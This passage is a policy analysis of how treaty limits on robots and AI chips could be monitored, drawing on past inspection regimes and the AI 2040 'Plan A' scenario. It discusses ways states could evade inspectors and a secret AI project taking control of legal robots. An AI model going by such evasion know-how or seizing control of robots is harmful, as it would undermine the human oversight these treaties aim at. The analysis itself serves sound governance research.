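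The German record also points to a risk in relying on whistleblowers, as several AI proposals do. People are more likely to report a violation if they think the treaty is fair. Most Germans considered Versailles a humiliation, and workers might see a robot cap the same way if they felt it was holding their country down.

### The bioweapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add them, and by 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. The draft would have required states to declare their most relevant sites, such as biodefense laboratories and vaccine plants. Inspectors would have visited some of these at random to check the declarations, and a state could have requested an investigation of a suspected violation.

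In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that inspections would put companies' trade secrets and biodefense work at risk and do little to catch or deter cheating. Both objections could hold at once. A visitor to a drug company could learn something valuable from the layout of a production line or the choice of a microbe. But a state could grow a weapon in an ordinary fermenter, clean the fermenter before the visit, and start again from a single vial.

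American drug companies had also had a bad experience in 1994, when Russian officials visited Pfizer sites under a separate arrangement among the United States, Britain and Russia. The visits settled nothing and probably hardened the industry's opposition. Supporters of the protocol replied that Britain and other countries had run practice visits in which companies protected their secrets through managed access. They also argued that random visits would make it riskier to hide a weapons program inside a declared plant. Without American support the negotiations stopped, and the convention still has no inspectorate.

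Robot makers could make the same complaint about secrets, but the complaint that inspections wouldn't catch cheats is much weaker for limits on the number of robots. A cheater couldn't produce 100,000 humanoids from a tiny hidden supply or quickly dispose of them, as it could with microbes. The complaint is nearly as strong for limits on software as it was for microbes, because a program is just as easy to remove before a visit.

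### Machine tools that lock when they move

In 1994 the American company McDonnell Douglas sold used machine tools to China for making airliners in Beijing. Some ended up at a plant in Nanchang that also did military work. Exporters can check the first buyer of a machine but often have little control over where it goes next.

Several Japanese manufacturers, including DMG Mori, now fit their machine tools with relocation sensors. Designs vary, but usually a motion sensor detects that someone has moved the machine, and the controller then keeps it from running. The owner has to contact the manufacturer, which checks the new address and user before unlocking the machine. An honest owner who is moving to a new building arranges this in advance.

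No treaty requires these sensors. Manufacturers install them mainly because Japanese export controls require them to satisfy the government that a sensitive machine will stay with its approved user. The sensors make diversion harder but not impossible. An owner might persuade a dealer to unlock the machine, or replace its controller, though that could make the machine less accurate. Journalists and researchers still find Japanese machine tools in Russian arms plants, although many of those machines may be too old to have a sensor.

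An industrial arm could carry the same device, since it already depends on a controller and its manufacturer usually stays in contact to service it. If China had to register 2.3 million arms, inspectors could use the sensors to find out which ones had moved since the last count. In Iraq, people had to go and look at the tags. But car plants rearrange their robots for new models, and if owners moved 5 percent of those arms each year, someone would have to process 115,000 unlocking requests, or about 315 a day.

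Relocation sensors work less well for humanoids and other mobile robots, which move all the time. These robots would need a location check instead, but satellite navigation is unreliable inside factories. Relocation sensors also can't detect a change of use, such as when a company converts a car plant into a robot-building line without moving the robot arms.

A treaty would also have to settle who holds the unlocking codes. Under export controls, the manufacturer holds them and answers to its own government. Many of China's robots come from Chinese companies, which the United States wouldn't trust to report a violation by their own government. A treaty would need a system that required both countries' approval to unlock a machine, and China would have to accept that the United States could leave some Chinese factories idle.

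### What a robot plant would need

The cases suggest that monitoring works best when the product is distinctive and can leave by only a few exits, the host consents, and people or equipment are always watching. The bottom two rows are inferences that apply these conditions to robots.

| | Distinctive product | Few exits | Host's consent | Continuous presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votkinsk | Yes, a large missile | Yes | Yes | Yes |
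| Iraq | Only at some stages of production | No | Under an embargo | Cameras at the main sites |
| Germany | Guns, but not lathes | No | No | In the country, but not at each plant |
| Bioweapons protocol | No | No | The United States refused | No |
| Relocation sensors | Yes, each machine has its own | Not needed | A condition of sale | Yes |
| Humanoid plant | Whole robots, but not kits of parts | If the owner closes the other gates | Unknown | Possible |
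| Car plant that could convert | No | Rarely | Unknown | Too expensive with people |

A humanoid plant could meet most of the conditions. The owner could send all freight through one gate, and inspectors could scan crates there and put cameras on the calibration stands. At 30 people per plant, as at Votkinsk, monitoring 40 large humanoid plants would take 1,200 people. Monitoring all 1,000 makers of robots and joints in the earlier treaty example would take 30,000, so inspectors would have to rely on cameras and surprise visits at smaller plants. They would use the same methods at car plants that could be converted to make robots, and would also check records of the parts those plants buy.

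Consent may be the hardest condition to meet. The INF Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each monitor one of the other's plants, although the one in Utah had stopped making motors for banned missiles a year before Soviet inspectors arrived. But inspections of robot factories would fall mostly on China, where most humanoid plants are. China would probably want something in return, such as inspections of American data centers.

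## Could control of AI chips stand in for control of robots?

A government that doubts it could inspect thousands of robot plants might prefer to control AI chips rather than count robots. It could argue that a robot without capable AI only repeats a fixed program. Robots depend on computing in three ways: developers use data centers to train the models that control them, remote computers direct some of them as they work, and most carry their own processors, called onboard compute.

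### Training a robot takes few chips

Many of the newest robots run vision-language-action models. Developers start with a model that already understands images and text, then train it on recordings of robots until it can turn a camera image and an instruction into movements. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) found that most of the recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A newer group has under a billion.

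In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models for handling objects typically took about 1 percent as much computing to train as frontier models. The table shows how long some training runs would take on 16 H100s running at half their peak speed. Sixteen is the most that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone hold outside monitored facilities. In two of the runs, *RoboAlign* (2026) taught a small model to reason about robot movements, and *FineVLA* (2026) taught a much larger one to describe robot videos in detail. The figures for the other runs are Epoch AI's estimates.

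| Training run | Operations | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| RoboAlign's reasoning model | 4.5 × 10²⁰ | 16 hours |
| FineVLA's video model | 1.8 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| NVIDIA's humanoid model GR00T N1.5, robot training only | About 10²³ | 5 months |
| GR00T N1.5, including the models it builds on | 5.8 × 10²³ | 2 years |
| NVIDIA's largest Cosmos model, which generates video | 3 × 10²⁴ | 12 years |
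| Grok 4, a frontier chatbot | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2,000 years |

A company that obeyed MIRI's draft would need approval to train another model like GR00T. Inspectors could refuse, or approve the run and check it. But a company that broke the rule could do the robot training in five months on an unmonitored rack of chips. A treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not cover any robot model in the table.

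Adapting a finished model to a new robot takes even less computing power. RoboAlign's developers trained the controller for their real robot in about three hours on two older A100 chips. Kadam and Parsa describe another model that trains in eight hours on one consumer graphics card, though its best results come from simulated tests.

Developers also need to train a model only once. NVIDIA has released GR00T N1.7 under an open license. The model has 3 billion parameters and takes up about 6 gigabytes, so it fits on a cheap memory stick. A state could copy it to a hundred robots or a million without training it again. A chip treaty could prevent developers from training better models, but it couldn't recall the ones already published.

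Halting frontier AI wouldn't necessarily halt robotics either. The blogger ameliakmichael points out that robotics labs build on small language and vision models that are already good enough at recognizing objects and following commands. New frontier models therefore don't usually lead directly to better robots.

Chip control might matter more for robots in the future. Epoch AI attributes the 1 percent figure to a shortage of robot data and to hardware constraints rather than limited access to training compute, since many of the strongest robot models come from labs that also train much larger models. The data shortage is easing. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes training on over 100,000 hours of robot recordings, about ten times as many as the model π0 used in 2024. With enough data, labs could use the chips they already have to increase the computing power spent on robot training a hundredfold,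 which would bring it well within the range that a chip treaty covers.

A limit on chips would slow robotics much more than it would today if most robot data came from large simulations. Simulating robots requires chips, while recording people at work requires cameras and paid workers. The Cosmos models supplied some of the training data for an earlier GR00T model, and the largest of them took three times as many operations as MIRI's draft would allow. Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety research, lists the future size of "simulation compute" as an open question.

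### Directing robots from a distance

A data center that directs robots gives inspectors more to check, because it has to keep running while they work. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends dividing control of a robot by how quickly each decision is needed. A distant data center can plan the task, a server in the building can choose the movements, and the robot should handle balance, force and emergency stops.

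Network delay is the main reason for this division. Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026), in *Offload or Overload*, tested robots with their computing done on board, nearby or in the cloud. A few tens of milliseconds of extra delay could reduce accuracy in handling objects by over 10 percent. The robots also had to send continuous video, which could saturate the network, and compressing the video could reduce accuracy by nearly 20 percent.

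Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, calculated how often a cloud server could update a robot's planned movements. They got about 43 updates a second on a fast network and fewer than four on a poor one, and they consider ten acceptable. (These are theoretical maximums, and real systems reach perhaps three-quarters of them.)

Developers can work around some of the delay by having the model plan a series of movements at once. Google's Gemini Robotics runs its main model in the cloud and a smaller part on the robot. Kadam and Parsa report that the system takes about a quarter of a second to respond but still sends the motors 50 commands a second. A navigation system with a similar division tolerates delays of up to six seconds, though delays matter less when driving down a corridor than when fitting a gear into a joint.

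If a large data center directed robots, inspectors could check that work like any other computing job and find out roughly how many robots it served. AI 2040 would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips in any data center, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Every robot that depended on those chips would then stop receiving instructions. This would be a powerful means of enforcement, but it would also give governments a good reason not to let their factories depend on such a data center.

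A factory owner would probably use a server in the building anyway, because it is faster than a remote one. Jiang and colleagues cite a test in which one consumer graphics card ran π0 with three cameras in 37 milliseconds. Each calculation planned about a second of movement, so the card could direct about 27 robot arms in turn. At that rate, 16 cards could direct more than 400 arms, and 16 H100s could direct even more. Either set would be within MIRI's limit. A large car plant with 2,000 arms might need only a few cabinets of equipment.

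### Processors inside the robot

Robots can also do without a server. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) reports that the AI model GR00T N1.7 took 119 milliseconds to plan 16 movements on the Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's current high-end robot processor. On an AMD processor sold for laptops and small desktop computers, the same model took 297 milliseconds, or about 19 milliseconds per movement. The robot in the test makes one movement every 50 milliseconds, so even the AMD processor was fast enough. A treaty that covered only specialized AI chips would not restrict processors like the AMD one.

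Better software can also make up for a weak processor. The π0.5 model took 405 milliseconds on the Thor in VLA-HWBench, but 127 in *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026). The tests weren't identical, but more efficient software probably explains much of the difference.

Batteries and memory put some limits on the computing a mobile robot can do onboard. Pohland and colleagues couldn't fit all the models for a mobile robot that handles objects onto a processor with 32 gigabytes of memory, and larger processors drained batteries up to 160 percent faster. A treaty could therefore cap onboard memory, which would at present force many mobile robots to rely on outside computers that inspectors might be able to monitor. A cap would do little to limit factory arms, which have mains power and can use a nearby server.

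A robot that gets all its instructions over a network is easier to control under a treaty, but it could also be easier to hijack. To prevent hijacking, Vermeer and colleagues suggest banning wireless reception except from authorized sources.

### How many H100s are in a million robots?

Robots could also undermine a chip treaty, because a large fleet contains a lot of computing power. The table compares the T5000, the larger version of the Thor (NVIDIA, 2026), with the standard data center version of the H100.

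| | Jetson T5000 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, 8-bit format | 5.17 × 10¹⁴ | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ |
| Memory | 128 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory speed | 273 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Fastest link to other chips | 12.5 GB/s, using four cables | 900 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 130 W | 700 W |

In the 8-bit format, a T5000 has 0.26 times the speed of an H100. The total for a million robots is:

1,000,000 × 0.26 ≈ 260,000 H100-equivalents

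That is more than twice the computing power of Colossus 1 in September 2024. In theory, the fleet could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in nine days.

In practice, the robots would make a very poor training cluster. Suppose each one holds a copy of a model with 7 billion parameters and trains it on 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The calculation takes about three seconds. To combine what they learned, each robot then has to send about 14 gigabytes and receive the same amount, which takes 37 minutes over a wireless connection of 100 megabits a second.

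Developers can have robots exchange data less often during training, but they can't easily get around each robot's memory limit. Training usually takes around 16 bytes per parameter, so a T5000 has room to train a model of at most 8 billion parameters. A 400-billion-parameter model would have to be split among at least 50 robots, which would need to exchange partial results constantly. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest successful decentralized training run at about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and that run used proper AI chips.

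Cables would help a lot. Robots parked in a depot and connected through all four of their fastest ports could send the 14 gigabytes in just over a second. Ten thousand robots connected this way would amount to a data center with 2,600 H100-equivalents. The owner would also need a great deal of fast network equipment, which has no obvious use in a robot depot.

Running finished models on robots is much easier than training new ones, because each robot can work alone. NVIDIA reports that its Thor robot computer, running the 32-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-32B, produces 79 tokens a second while handling up to eight requests at once. A million parked robots could therefore handle eight million requests at once, each at about ten tokens a second. The largest frontier models probably wouldn't fit in a robot's memory, but a state that had promised to run only approved models could run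 smaller forbidden ones on its robots overnight. It could also use the robots to generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning, then train on the results in a small hidden data center.

Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing AI 2040, write that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that states could declare. Limits on those data centers would miss the processors inside robots. This loophole is small now. A million T5000 robot processors would equal about 1.7 percent of the world's AI computing power in January 2026, and that total is growing fast, while humanoids are still rare and most of them probably have weaker processors. But 100 million robots with T5000s would have as much computing power as 26 million H100s.

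The treaty could close this loophole by counting robot processors toward MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but then anyone with 62 of these robots would be over the limit, and an ordinary warehouse with that many would become a monitored facility. If the processors don't count, a cheat could buy them without the robots. Sixty-two development kits at $3,499 each would cost about $217,000, less than half of what MIRI says 16 H100s cost.

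AI 2040 addresses a similar problem with phones and laptops. According to Astral Codex Ten, if production of consumer devices were on course to reach about twice current levels, governments could cap it with tradable permits or have makers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI. Blocking training would be reasonable for robots too, but a robot has to run models to work, so the redesign wouldn't affect the eight million requests.

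### Which robot limits could a chip treaty support?

A chip treaty could help most with limits on advanced autonomy. Inspectors could refuse to approve large new AI models for robots and the simulations that supply their training data. They could also register high-end onboard processors to get a rough count of the most capable robots. A rule that no single data center may direct more than, say, 10,000 robots would suit a chip treaty even better, because inspectors would already be checking the data center's work.

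Controlling AI chips could do very little to enforce a cap on the number of robots. Most industrial robots repeat fixed programs on simple controllers, and Fanuc's robots were building other robots long before vision-language-action models existed. If every AI data center shut down, conventional automated plants could continue much as before. A chip treaty also couldn't enforce a ban on particular uses, since an approved model that assembles washing machines might assemble humanoid robots just as well.

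Davidson and Hadshar worry about a harder case, in which AI runs whole networks of factories that build more factories. Today's small models can't do this. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some with nearly perfect test scores fail after small changes to the scene. If planning production and fixing breakdowns turns out to require frontier AI, a chip treaty could hold back these networks even as the number of robots grew. But small models might become good enough to do the manual work, and a state with plenty of engineers could have people do the planning. Its factories would probably grow more slowly than fully automated ones, but chip inspectors would find almost nothing.

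## Would permits and monitored zones reveal cheating in time?

The only detailed proposal for a robot cap is in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It describes, year by year, how governments could delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way. *AI 2040* forecasts superintelligence in 2030 by default, or in 2040 under its recommended "Plan A". Under that plan, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's data centers, and other countries join them. AI still improves under the deal and becomes good enough to run factories. By 2033, US output is growing by more than 80 percent a year, so the deal has to cover robots too.

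### Zones, caps and permits

Plan A would confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, which member states would monitor much as they would data centers. Member states would also limit growth in robot and computing production to fourfold a year. In 2032, the United States would have a cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Companies would trade permits under the cap, and demand for robots would be so high that a permit for one would cost around $200,000.

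The cap is very loose by today's standards. Even if the United States owned every humanoid shipped worldwide in 2025 and the first nine months of 2026, its fleet would have to double about every seven months to reach 80 million by the end of 2032.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, gives two reasons for restricting growth: somebody could use powerful new technology to make bioweapons, and rival countries could grow at different rates. If the US and Chinese economies started at the same size and grew by 150 and 100 percent a year, the US economy would be nine times as big as China's after ten years. A shared limit on growth rates addresses the rivalry, because two robot fleets that both quadruple keep the same ratio.

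Permits would help a government police its own companies. Each permit ties a robot to an owner, and owners who have paid $200,000 per robot have reason to report competitors who haven't. But permits also make cheating more profitable, because a company that hid 10,000 robots would save $2 billion. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a humanoid working day and night at twice the average worker's pace would do $240,000 worth of manual labor a year, so a permit would pay for itself in ten months.

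But a government that issues permits can also run a fleet without them. Other states would have to check the total themselves, perhaps through a shared register in which a permit is valid only after both the United States and China have signed it.

### Guarding a boundary

Zones would let inspectors guard boundaries and investigate any robots they find outside, instead of judging what every factory is doing. Even a good test applied to every factory could flag 5,000 innocent plants to find nine guilty ones. An AI-directed robot working outside a zone breaks the rule whatever it makes, so inspectors don't have to decide whether a washing machine plant could build humanoids at night. Satellites can already spot a large factory going up, and a new one outside the zones would be stronger evidence of cheating because fewer would have an innocent explanation.

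But the boundary would have to be very tight. To grow from 20 million robots to 80 million in a year, American factories would have to build about 164,000 a day. If 1 percent of those robots slipped out, a hidden fleet would gain 600,000 a year. Portal monitoring could detect whole robots in trucks, but inspectors would also need a material balance inside the zone to detect smuggled joints and false scrap reports.

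A bigger difficulty is that ordinary robots are already widespread. China has about 2.3 million industrial arms, most of them running fixed programs in plants that nobody would want to move. If the treaty leaves them where they are, their owners can load AI controllers after an inspection. A state that converted a third of China's arms would have nearly 800,000 AI-directed robots outside the zones without building any new ones. Inspectors would then again have to judge what a machine's software can do.

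AI could also direct human workers through their phones, as Kokotajlo expects. Davidson and Hadshar think this might raise physical output about tenfold, by making workers more productive, running companies better and moving people from office jobs to manual ones. A robot count would miss this increase. The zone rule applies to AI-run industry in general, so it would cover this work in principle, but an inspector would see only people wearing headsets in a factory.

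### How long would a hidden fleet need?

Monitoring is adequate if states can find a violation and respond before it matters. For a hidden fleet that grows at a steady rate, the time available is:

time = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ hidden stock)

The logarithm is the number of doublings. Suppose a state hides 800,000 robots, 1 percent of the American cap for 2032, and wants 80 million. Its fleet must grow 100-fold, which takes 6.6 doublings, or about 3.3 years at six months each. The table varies both assumptions.

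| Doubling time | From 80,000 robots | From 800,000 | From 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 14 months | 9 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 5 years | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 20 years | 10 years |

If inspectors took a year to find the 800,000 hidden robots and governments took another six months to act, a fleet that doubled every six months would have reached 6.4 million, or 8 percent of its target of 80 million. A fleet that doubled every six weeks would have passed the target before inspectors found it. Counting robots well enough to cut the hidden stock to a tenth would delay the target by only 3.3 doublings, which is 20 months in the first case and 20 weeks in the second.

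### Where the doubling times come from

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate an initial doubling time of about a year. The one they trust more compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that value were new factories and machines, that capital would double in about two years. This leaves out the cost of human labor, but they think running factories day and night would more than make up for it. Skilled AI management might then cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

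Davidson and Hadshar's second method estimates how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself. One that costs $100,000 to make and does $240,000 of work a year would take five months. But that cost is for a humanoid made in an existing factory, and a fleet that doubles in five months needs new factories just as fast. Building factories in weeks would cost far more than building them in a year or two. They think these extra costs stop mattering at a doubling time of around two years, and that savings on human engineers and managers reduce the estimate to about one year.

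The estimate of "a year" is uncertain. The paper's appendix concludes that the first doublings would take "a few years", and notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. If a doubling takes three years instead of one, the time calculated for 800,000 robots rises from under seven years to 20.

Current figures are closer to the slow end. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that production doubles about every three years on average across robot types, and can't grow much faster at first because new factories take time to build. High-precision reducers, such as strain-wave gears, currently limit humanoid production to roughly 500,000 a year, though Epoch AI expects that limit to rise.

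*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models a whole economy in which robots and AI have replaced every worker but production methods stay the same. Energy output doubles in about four years, then doubles again in about two. The first doubling is slow because the industries that make machines are a small part of the US economy and have to expand before anything else can.

A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion good robots. Even this timeline requires fast growth, since going from 1,000 robots to 100 million in that time means doubling every 7 to 14 months. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when the growth starts. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, which would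 bring the start much closer.

Growth could also speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on other industries, that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Starting from a one-year doubling time, 800,000 hidden robots would then reach 80 million in two to six years instead of 6.6. By analogy with animals, they estimate that the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks. The first row of the table is based on rats, which can double in number in about six weeks.

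### Which inputs would show?

A fleet that grew a hundredfold would need a lot of material. This table follows a hidden fleet that starts with 800,000 humanoids and doubles every six months. It assumes that each robot has 14 strain-wave gears and 3 kilograms of rare-earth magnets, as in the earlier examples, and needs 10 square meters of workspace.

| | Robots built | Gears needed | Magnets needed | Workspace at the end |
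|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2.4 million | 34 million | 7,200 tonnes | 32 km² |
| Year 2 | 9.6 million | 134 million | 29,000 tonnes | 128 km² |
| Year 3 | 38 million | 540 million | 115,000 tonnes | 512 km² |
| Next 4 months | 29 million | 400 million | 86,000 tonnes | 800 km² |

The hidden fleet's demand for gears would be the first to stand out against today's industry. Epoch AI's ceiling of 500,000 humanoids a year corresponds to about 7 million gears, and the fleet would need almost five times that many in its first year. Its magnets would take about 4 percent of current world output in the first year and more than half in the third. By the end, the robots would need floor space equal to the area of New York City.

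Machine tools would be another clue, because a state can't expand gear production that fast without buying or building many more of them. Electricity use would be a weaker clue. At an average of 500 watts each, 80 million robots would use 40 gigawatts, less than 4 percent of what China consumes, although the steelworks and other plants supplying them would use much more. Processor purchases might go unnoticed. If one consumer graphics card can direct 27 robots, the fleet would need about 3 million cards over three years, and companies sell tens of millions a year.

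But Plan A's legal robots would need the same inputs. Their number would grow fourfold a year, which means doubling every six months. A hidden fleet that started at 1 percent of the American fleet and doubled just as fast would stay at 1 percent, using about 1 percent of the gears and magnets. An error of that size is easy to miss in a material balance.

A hidden fleet 1 percent the size of the legal one would also do little harm while the deal lasted, since so few extra robots would give a state no decisive advantage. If the hidden fleet grew faster than the legal one, doubling every three months, it would catch up in 3.3 years, but each fleet would then have 8 billion robots, too many to hide. The hidden fleet would be dangerous if it kept growing after the legal fleet's growth slowed or the legal fleet disappeared.

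### Hidden chips don't multiply

AI Futures Project estimates that states could trace 98.5 percent of existing AI chips through customer records and the size of data centers. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and gain a decisive advantage. The group wants to finish its plan before then.

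In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. That would be enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in five days and easily break any threshold under discussion today. The scenario's case for catching cheating in time rests on how much more research and computing superintelligence would take.

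The breakout formula doesn't apply to these chips, because chips can't make more chips. To add to a hidden stock, a cheat would need a chip plant, which is far harder to hide than a robot workshop. Existing chips also wear out, and one reader of AI Futures Project's announcement suggests that most last about five years. The legal stock grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, so a hidden share of 1.5 percent would shrink to 0.015 percent. Hidden robots, by contrast, could keep up with a growing legal fleet by building more robots.

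Better algorithms could make the hidden chips more dangerous. A reader of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* asked whether a secret project might develop a brainlike design that needed much less computing. The reply was that such sudden breakthroughs have been rare at scales far below the frontier. That is reasonable evidence about the past, but the plan would put far more capable AI researchers to work than any earlier period had. AI Futures Project prefers to let computing grow while restraining new algorithms because algorithms, unlike data centers, can leak to secret projects.

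### What happens if the deal collapses?

A state could also leave Plan A openly, expel the inspectors and take over the robots in its own zones. Other states would know at once, but the violator would already have 80 million robots and wouldn't need time to build a hidden fleet. Plan A addresses this risk through mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side destroys the other's data centers if the other cheats. The United States puts its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. Each side's chips also need regular coded messages from the other to keep working.

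Davidson supports much of the plan but doubts this part. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that the growing stock of chips would make a failure of the deal more dangerous. Computing power rises about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal could take two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and perhaps a day if it failed in 2040.

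A reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that some experiments take a week no matter how many chips are available. A year of progress could fit into a day only if nearly all such waits were avoided. This is a good objection to the one-day figure, but even two weeks would be too short for a treaty whose members investigate before they act.

Robots make the threat of destruction harder to carry out. Davidson points out that a state with billions of robots could quickly rebuild its chip plants and then its data centers, so its rival would have to destroy the robots and chip plants as well as the data centers, which would mean destroying most of the physical economy. He thinks leaders are unlikely to do this because the other state would destroy their economy in return.

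China would have a further reason to hesitate. By 2040 the plan gives the United States 35 percent of the world's computing power and China 20 percent. Each country also keeps chips in storage, in proportion to what it held before the deal, when the United States had 80 percent and China 8 percent. If both sides destroyed the active data centers, the American advantage would grow from less than twofold to tenfold.

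Enforcement would also make small counting errors matter more. If both sides destroyed their legal robots, a state with 800,000 hidden ones might have the largest fleet in the world. An inspectorate that could tolerate a 1 percent error in normal times would need to be much more accurate if the destruction of legal fleets were a real possibility.

Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb data centers when they detected a violation, without a human decision. That would be reckless for robot factories, because monitoring them would produce so many false alarms. He also offers an alternative to the whole approach, which is to stop building chips and chip plants and let AI improve slowly through software. States would then have less to destroy, and could still add chips later if the software route looked unsafe.

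Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work*, says a version of Plan A that mainly limited computing would be easier to enforce than Plan A itself. Kokotajlo has said that a similar proposal, to dismantle the chip industry, might be as good as Plan A or better. But he worries that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain a much larger advantage in a world without big data centers.

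In the same exchange, a reader argued that a secret AI project in a world with few robots would have to build its own, and that other states would very likely notice and bomb it. Under Plan A, the project could instead take control of robots already working legally. A lower robot cap would therefore give more warning even if inspectors got no better at finding hidden fleets.

### Evidence that leaders explain away

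Inspectors can only produce evidence, and governments have to act on it. Suppose inspectors find 30,000 robot arms with AI controllers outside a monitored zone. The host country says that a supplier loaded the wrong update and promises to remove it. Its rival may prefer to believe this, because enforcing the limits would destroy both economies. Governments knew for a decade that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was false, and enforcing that treaty risked far less damage.

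One of the announcement's readers imagines the same thing happening with AI research. An Indian company publishes too little about a new training method, and its regulator lets it through. By the time American officials object, other companies have copied the method and no catastrophe has followed, so nobody forces a confrontation. The reader expects such muddled enforcement to slow AI by a factor of two at most and to reward countries that bend the rules. The reader would trust governments more with physical objects such as chips, but a robot arm falls outside the rules because of its software, which is not a physical object.

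*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the related complaint that the plan has no procedures for reaching decisions. The reply defending the plan concedes that countries would have to handle disputes case by case, and welcomes a better structure. It argues that open research and the threat of destruction would still be a large improvement on having no deal. That may be true of AI research, which everyone could examine. For robots, a member state would at least need to know in advance how many unexplained machines count as a violation and who decides.

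The scenario also relies on lie detectors, which become reliable for AI systems in 2037, five years after the 2032 cap, and later make it hard for officials to hide cheating. An official who refused the test would look guilty. No such detector exists today. If one did, inspectors checking robot factories could ask a plant manager what the robots had been doing and tell whether the answer was honest.

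### Who would pay for the cap?

At $200,000 each, permits for 80 million robots would be worth $16 trillion, about half of current annual US output. Critics can fairly say that such a high price shows how much production the cap prevents. Supporters of the plan answer that the restricted economy would still grow faster than almost anyone now expects. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would deliver triple-digit growth to optimists who hope for double digits in the 2030s.

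Both arguments depend on the forecast. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz finds the economic projections too optimistic but not crazy, and thinks the plan could survive much slower growth. With slower growth, a robot cap would be easier to accept because it might not restrict anyone. If American companies wanted only 10 million robots in 2032, permits under an 80-million cap would be nearly worthless. Inspectors would have fewer robots to count, and companies would have little reason to hide any.

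Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a plan can be easy to check and still impossible to adopt. American laboratories and data centers are private property, Congress controls spending, courts hear property claims, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. Limits on robots would involve many more owners. A president could negotiate with a few chip designers, but moving AI-run factories into zones would affect manufacturers in most states, their workers, and the towns that would lose the factories.

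### Dividing the caps

The United States and China have nearly opposite strengths. Plan A projects that the United States will have ten times as much computing power as China before the deal. In 2025, China installed about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States. The table shows what China would get under three simple rules if the American caps stayed at the scenario's 2032 levels.

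| Rule | China's robot cap | China's computing cap, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Keep present shares | About 740 million | 500 million |
| Equal caps | 80 million | 5 billion |
| Equal caps per person | About 330 million | About 20 billion |

Neither country would accept the same rule for both robots and computing. China would want to keep its share of robots and equalize computing, while the United States would want to keep its share of computing and equalize robots. The obvious bargain is for each to give up part of its lead. Plan A already moves China much closer to the United States in computing, and Davidson worries that this would leave China dominant if the deal failed, because China would still have its industrial advantage. Also reducing China's lead in robots would partly address this concern.

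Equal caps wouldn't give equal security, though. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that the same robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. ChinaTalk's *The Robots Are Here* attributes China's cheaper humanoids to its supply chains, its skill at making actuators, and its companies' practice of making most of their own parts. If China could double a fleet in six months and the United States needed a year, 800,000 hidden robots could become 80 million in 3.3 years in China and 6.6 years in the United States. American negotiators might therefore ask for a lower Chinese cap or more frequent inspections in China, and China would probably call either discriminatory.

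The order of negotiations matters as well. China's main reason to sign the deal proposed in Plan A is that it is losing the AI race. Plan A accepts that its argument would be much weaker if China caught up, although the United States might then want a deal more. If the two countries agreed on chips in 2029 and left robots until 2032, the United States would have given up much of its lead in computing before China had conceded anything on robots. Leaving robots out would make the first agreement easier to reach, but it would also remove the most natural trade, American concessions on chips for Chinese concessions on robots.

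Governments could start registering robots before they agree on shares. A register that missed 1 percent of recent humanoid shipments would leave about 550 robots hidden. If their number doubled every six months, they would need 17 doublings, or more than eight years, to reach 80 million. Once the United States has 80 million robots, missing 1 percent would leave 800,000 hidden, and those could reach 80 million in only 3.3 years at the same rate.
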